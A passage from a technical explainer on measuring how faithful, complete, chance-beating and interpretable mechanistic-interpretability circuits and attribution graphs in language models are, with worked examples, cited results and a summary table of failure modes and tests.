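The gain per node shrinks steadily, with no sudden drop. Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 0.12 to the score, while the last 99 nodes add only 0.04. If a reader needs two minutes per node, the smallest graph takes just under an hour and the largest takes nearly eight. Most people would stop at 55 or 137 nodes, but the choice depends on their patience and the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep important paths while keeping the graph manageable, and they call the choice arbitrary.

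These figures cover a single prompt, and a graph for another prompt could need many more nodes to reach the same score. The table also leaves out edges, which usually far outnumber nodes. The completeness score measures influence inside the replacement model, so a graph that scores 0.87 could still mispredict the effect of ablating its nodes in the original model.

### An effective number of units

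It would be convenient to have one number for how widely an effect is spread. A candidate is the effective number of units,

N = (Σ|a|)² / Σa²

where a is each unit's effect on the output. If n units have equal effects, N is exactly n. If one unit has nearly all the effect, N is close to 1. Ecologists use the same formula to compare how evenly individuals are spread over species. It serves here as an illustration and is not an established test for circuits.

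The formula has a serious blind spot. Suppose one unit has an effect of 0.5 and fifty others have an effect of 0.01 each. The effects add up to 1, and their squares add up to 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255, so N is 1 / 0.255, or about 3.9. This suggests a circuit of four units, but half of the effect lies in the fifty small ones. Squaring makes small effects almost disappear, however many there are. Counting the units needed for 90% of the total effect exposes the problem:

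| Effects | Effective number | Units needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units of 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 units of 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 unit of 0.5 and 50 of 0.01 | 3.9 | 41 |

The first and last rows have almost the same effective number, but the last needs ten times as many units. When the two measures differ this much, the mechanism has a strong core and a long tail, and anyone who describes only the core should also report how much lies in the tail.

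Both measures depend on how the dictionary divides features. If a dictionary splits one latent into ten interchangeable parts, the effective number can rise tenfold without any change in the model. A test on pairs of units can help to find such duplicates. Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, use one when they choose which cross-layer latents to keep:

synergy = m(both) − m(first alone) − m(second alone)

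Here m is the share of the behaviour that the latents recover. Negative synergy suggests two latents overlap, since together they add less than expected from their separate effects. Positive synergy suggests they work better together. In Llama-3.2-1B, a latent for tokens beginning with J had a synergy of about −0.375 with a latent for "Jacob" and about +0.156 with a latent for given names. Chen and colleagues interpret the first pair as redundant, and think the second combines a spelling clue with evidence that the word is a name.

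A graph with 100 latents has 4,950 pairs, so Chen and colleagues tested each borderline latent against only eight others. Testing pairs is still worthwhile because ablating one latent at a time often shows no effect. In their experiments, only about 185 latents in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any measurable effect on average when ablated alone, which they attribute to redundancy and compensation. An effective number calculated from single ablations would therefore miss many latents that matter as a group.

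### Controls for chance

A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.2 may score no better than a random circuit of the same size. Wu and Barez found that randomly chosen edges had an NDF of about 0.1 to 0.2 on MMLU and on the harder set of science exam questions from ARC, so a circuit with an NDF of 0.2 on these benchmarks explains essentially nothing. Random circuits score above 0 because they sometimes land near the model's result by accident, and the score is capped so that it can't go below 0 on other prompts and cancel out these accidental successes. With the standard search, circuits for astronomy questions needed about 100,000 edges before they beat random ones.

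Complement circuits, which contain everything except the circuit under test, also scored about 0.1 to 0.2. They scored low for every search method, including those that had found poor circuits. A low complement score therefore does not show that a circuit is the right one, although it is the usual evidence that the circuit is necessary. Removing a moderately important set of edges can be enough to break the behaviour.

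A fair random control needs a similar mix of components to the circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components but make up as much as 41% of a circuit. An unmatched random set would consist almost entirely of attention heads, and ablating it might do little harm just because heads are smaller than MLP blocks. Li and Subramani avoid this problem by drawing matched random sets from outside the circuit.

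For latents, the comparison should at least be limited to those active on the prompt, since ablating an inactive latent changes nothing. Chen and colleagues did this for the indirect-object task. They needed about 4,000 random active latents to match the predictions they got from 100 chosen by attribution. But the chosen latents were still a long way from reproducing the model's preference for the right name:

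| Latents kept per prompt | Faithfulness, Llama-3.2-1B | Faithfulness, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.35 or less |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 0.43 | 0.55 |

Quadrupling the number of latents raised faithfulness from 0.34 to 0.55 in Gemma and from 0.30 to 0.43 in Llama, so faithfulness rises slowly over the range of circuit sizes a person could read. It also varied widely. With 100 latents in Gemma, the standard deviation was 0.44, larger than the mean. A circuit can need forty times fewer latents than a random selection would and still leave out more than half of the behaviour.

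A tougher control than random latents is to keep the latents with the highest activations, whether or not they affect the answer. On the indirect-object task in Llama, 100 such latents gave a KL divergence of 1.52 from the model's predictions, compared with 1.12 for latents chosen by the best attribution method. On a task of completing a function's documentation in Gemma, the figures were 0.43 and 0.36. Attribution hardly improved on activation there, which a comparison with random latents alone might not have shown.

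### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes formal tests based on three ideal properties: a circuit should perform about as well as the model, contain all the information critical to the task, and be as small as possible. The paper develops a strict test for each property and two flexible tests in which the researcher chooses what to compare the circuit with. For example, the researcher can test whether the circuit is more faithful than 90% of random circuits.

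A statistical test shows how easily a circuit could pass a simple comparison by chance. Suppose a circuit should beat at least 90% of random circuits of its size, and a researcher draws 100 of them. If the circuit beats 93, it passes the simple comparison. But a circuit that truly beats only 90% would do at least this well about 21% of the time, so the result is weak evidence. If it beats 97, that probability is about 0.8%, and the researcher can conclude with some confidence that the circuit's true rate is above 90%.

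A circuit can beat every random circuit and still miss most of the behaviour, for example if it scores 0.25 when random circuits score between 0.1 and 0.2. The result also depends on the reference set, because beating random edges is much easier than beating random sets of highly active latents. Requiring a circuit to be as small as possible can also conflict with requiring it to be complete, because a minimal circuit leaves out duplicate heads.

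### How the choice of ablation changes the score

All the scores based on ablation depend on how the researcher ablates. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) breaks the procedure into six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the units | Heads and MLPs; heads with separate inputs; neurons; sparse features |
| What to cut | Nodes, edges or whole branches |
| Replacement value | Another input's value, zero, the mean or noise |
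| Token positions | All, or specific ones |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one |
| What to ablate | The circuit or its complement |

These options allow 4 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 384 combinations, although not all of them make sense. The paper compares several well-known circuit studies and finds that no two make all the same choices. Their faithfulness scores are therefore not directly comparable. Ameisen and colleagues cite the paper for its finding that seemingly minor changes in method can greatly alter a score.

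A unit's measured importance depends on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 on the current prompt, an average of 4 over the dataset and a value of 1 on a contrasting prompt, and adds 0.5 logits per unit of activation. Setting it to zero removes 2.5 logits, five times as much as the 0.5 removed by using its average. Using the contrasting value removes 2. A threshold of 1 logit would keep the unit in the circuits found with zero and the contrasting value, but not in the one found with the average.

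The contrasting prompt also determines what the circuit explains. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark changes the option labels, for example from letters to numbers. Wu and Barez argue that the resulting circuits mostly show how the model matches labels. Their contrasting prompt instead keeps the options and replaces the question with "Which is the most possible answer?", so the circuit has to include whatever connects the question to the right option. Both circuits could be faithful for their own contrasting prompts, but only the second addresses how the model works out the answer.

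A researcher can check for this by repeating the test with several replacement values. If a circuit scores 0.9 with mean ablation and 0.3 with values from other prompts, the units outside it probably carry information that the averages happened to supply. Reporting only the 0.9 would hide this. If the scores agree, the conclusion is safer, although the replacement methods could still share a fault.

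### Do the labels fit?

None of the measurements so far involves a reader. A circuit with 20 nodes and a faithfulness of 1 is useless as an explanation if the labels are wrong. Chen and colleagues had a language model label the latents in their circuits, then tested the labels on text that had nothing to do with the task. They used three scores from an existing evaluation framework called FADE:

- Clarity tests whether text written to match the label activates the latent more than other text does.
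- Purity tests whether the label separates real passages that strongly activate the latent from passages that do not.
- Responsiveness tests whether real passages that match the label consistently activate the latent.

The table gives the scores for the documentation task with their best overall selection method:

| | Llama, 50 latents | Llama, 100 latents | Gemma, 50 latents | Gemma, 100 latents |
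|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Purity | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Responsiveness | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Every score fell when the number of latents per prompt doubled, so the larger circuits had more labels and worse ones. A plot of label quality against circuit size would complement the faithfulness curve, because a circuit stops being useful when nobody can describe the nodes it still needs.

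However, all three scores concern when a latent is active, and a circuit is also meant to explain what the latent does. A label such as "words beginning with J" could get perfect scores without indicating whether the latent promotes names, suppresses verbs or has no effect on the answer. The test passages were also ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, and a latent may play a different role in a function's documentation.

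Probe prompting, an automated method for grouping latents in attribution graphs, tests labels on purpose-built prompts. For a graph about Dallas and Austin, it might use "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The method records where in each prompt a latent is most active. A latent that peaks on "Dallas" in most contexts gets the label "Dallas", while one that peaks on "is" just before "Austin" gets the label "Say (Austin)". The method is meant to replace about two hours of expert work per prompt.

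On five prompts, the graphs made from these groups had an average replacement score of 0.54 and an average completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the full graphs. These scores show that the selected latents carry much of the influence, but they are almost useless for judging the groups, because sorting the same latents into different groups, even meaningless ones, barely changes either score. The developer therefore also measured how consistently the members of a group behave, and the method did better on this measure than two kinds of geometric clustering. The original experiments did not include interventions on the groups, so they did not test whether the labels describe causes.

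The groups also transferred only partly to prompts that named a different city, with about 64% of their latents carrying over. The overlap was 80% to 92% in early layers and 50% or less in late ones. Someone who had learned the Dallas graph would understand much of how the model reads a similar question but less of how it produces the answer.

### Can a reader predict an intervention?

The most demanding test of a circuit is whether it helps someone predict the effect of changing the model. SHIFT came close to this, because people used labels to decide which latents to delete from a classifier. In another good example, Gao and colleagues predicted errors from their bracket circuit, although this involved changing the input and not the circuit.

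Most interventions on attribution graphs are easier tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a whole supernode and check whether other supernodes move in the expected direction. They also try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect, and they can adjust the strength of the intervention. In the "DAG" example, reversing the "say _A" supernode had only a minor effect on the answer at its normal strength, but a visible one at five times that strength. They often have to push latents well below zero to change the output at all, probably because the perturbation captures only part of the mechanism. If researchers choose the layer and strength after seeing the results, a confirmed prediction is weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs imply much finer predictions than these experiments test.

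Wu and Barez tested whether circuits with higher NDF are also more useful for an intervention. They took 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small strongly preferred "he" or "she" in line with a stereotype, and found ten circuits for each prompt. They used SAEs to identify gender-related latents in the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF, and set those latents to zero. This reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest. The reduction per zeroed latent was also larger for the highest-NDF circuits, so the difference wasn't merely due to zeroing more latents.

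This is some of the best evidence that faithfulness matters in practice. But the effect was small in absolute terms. The average difference in probability between "he" and "she" was 0.54, and the best circuits reduced it by only 0.06. The researchers also kept only prompts whose best circuit scored above 0.8, so the result may not hold where good circuits are harder to find.

To fully test a reader's understanding, researchers would choose the interventions in advance, including their layers and strengths, and apply them to new prompts. Readers would see the graph and its labels and predict each new output before the experiment was run. The test also needs a control group that sees only the prompts and the names of the suppressed latents, because anyone can guess that suppressing a latent called "Texas" will disturb the answer "Austin", and a correct guess may not depend on the graph's arrows.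 Suppose readers with the graph predict 30 of 40 results correctly and the control group predicts 26. The graph has then added only 4 correct predictions, even though readers who had it were right 75% of the time. A third group could receive the same graph with its labels shuffled, to show whether the labels or the structure helped.

Language models could serve as readers, which would make it practical to test hundreds of graphs. But if published accounts of the same circuits were in their training data, they might do well by recalling those accounts rather than by reading the graphs. New behaviours would therefore be a better test than the Dallas and Austin example.

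### Which measurement detects which failure

| How the circuit fails | Measurement that detects it | Is there an agreed threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is spread over too many units | Faithfulness at many sizes, and the number of units needed for 90% of the effect | No |
| Dictionary errors carry much of the influence | Completeness and replacement scores | No |
| Pruning removed too much | Completeness score against number of nodes | No; the common default of 80% of influence is arbitrary |
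| Other units can do the same job | Ablation of the circuit, and tests on pairs or groups of units | No, though the ideal completeness by ablation is 0 |
| It does no better than chance | Matched random circuits and a hypothesis test | Only the usual statistical conventions; the choice of comparison is open |
| Its score depends on the method | Repeated tests with different ablations | No |
| It skips or invents steps | Perturbation of both the original and the replacement model | No |
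| It changes from example to example | Reuse of units across examples | No |
| It matters just as much for other tasks | Specificity gap | No, though a gap of 0 means no specificity |
| Its labels do not fit its units | Clarity, purity and responsiveness | No |
| It does not help a reader | Predictions of new interventions, compared with readers who lack the graph | No, and there is no standard test |
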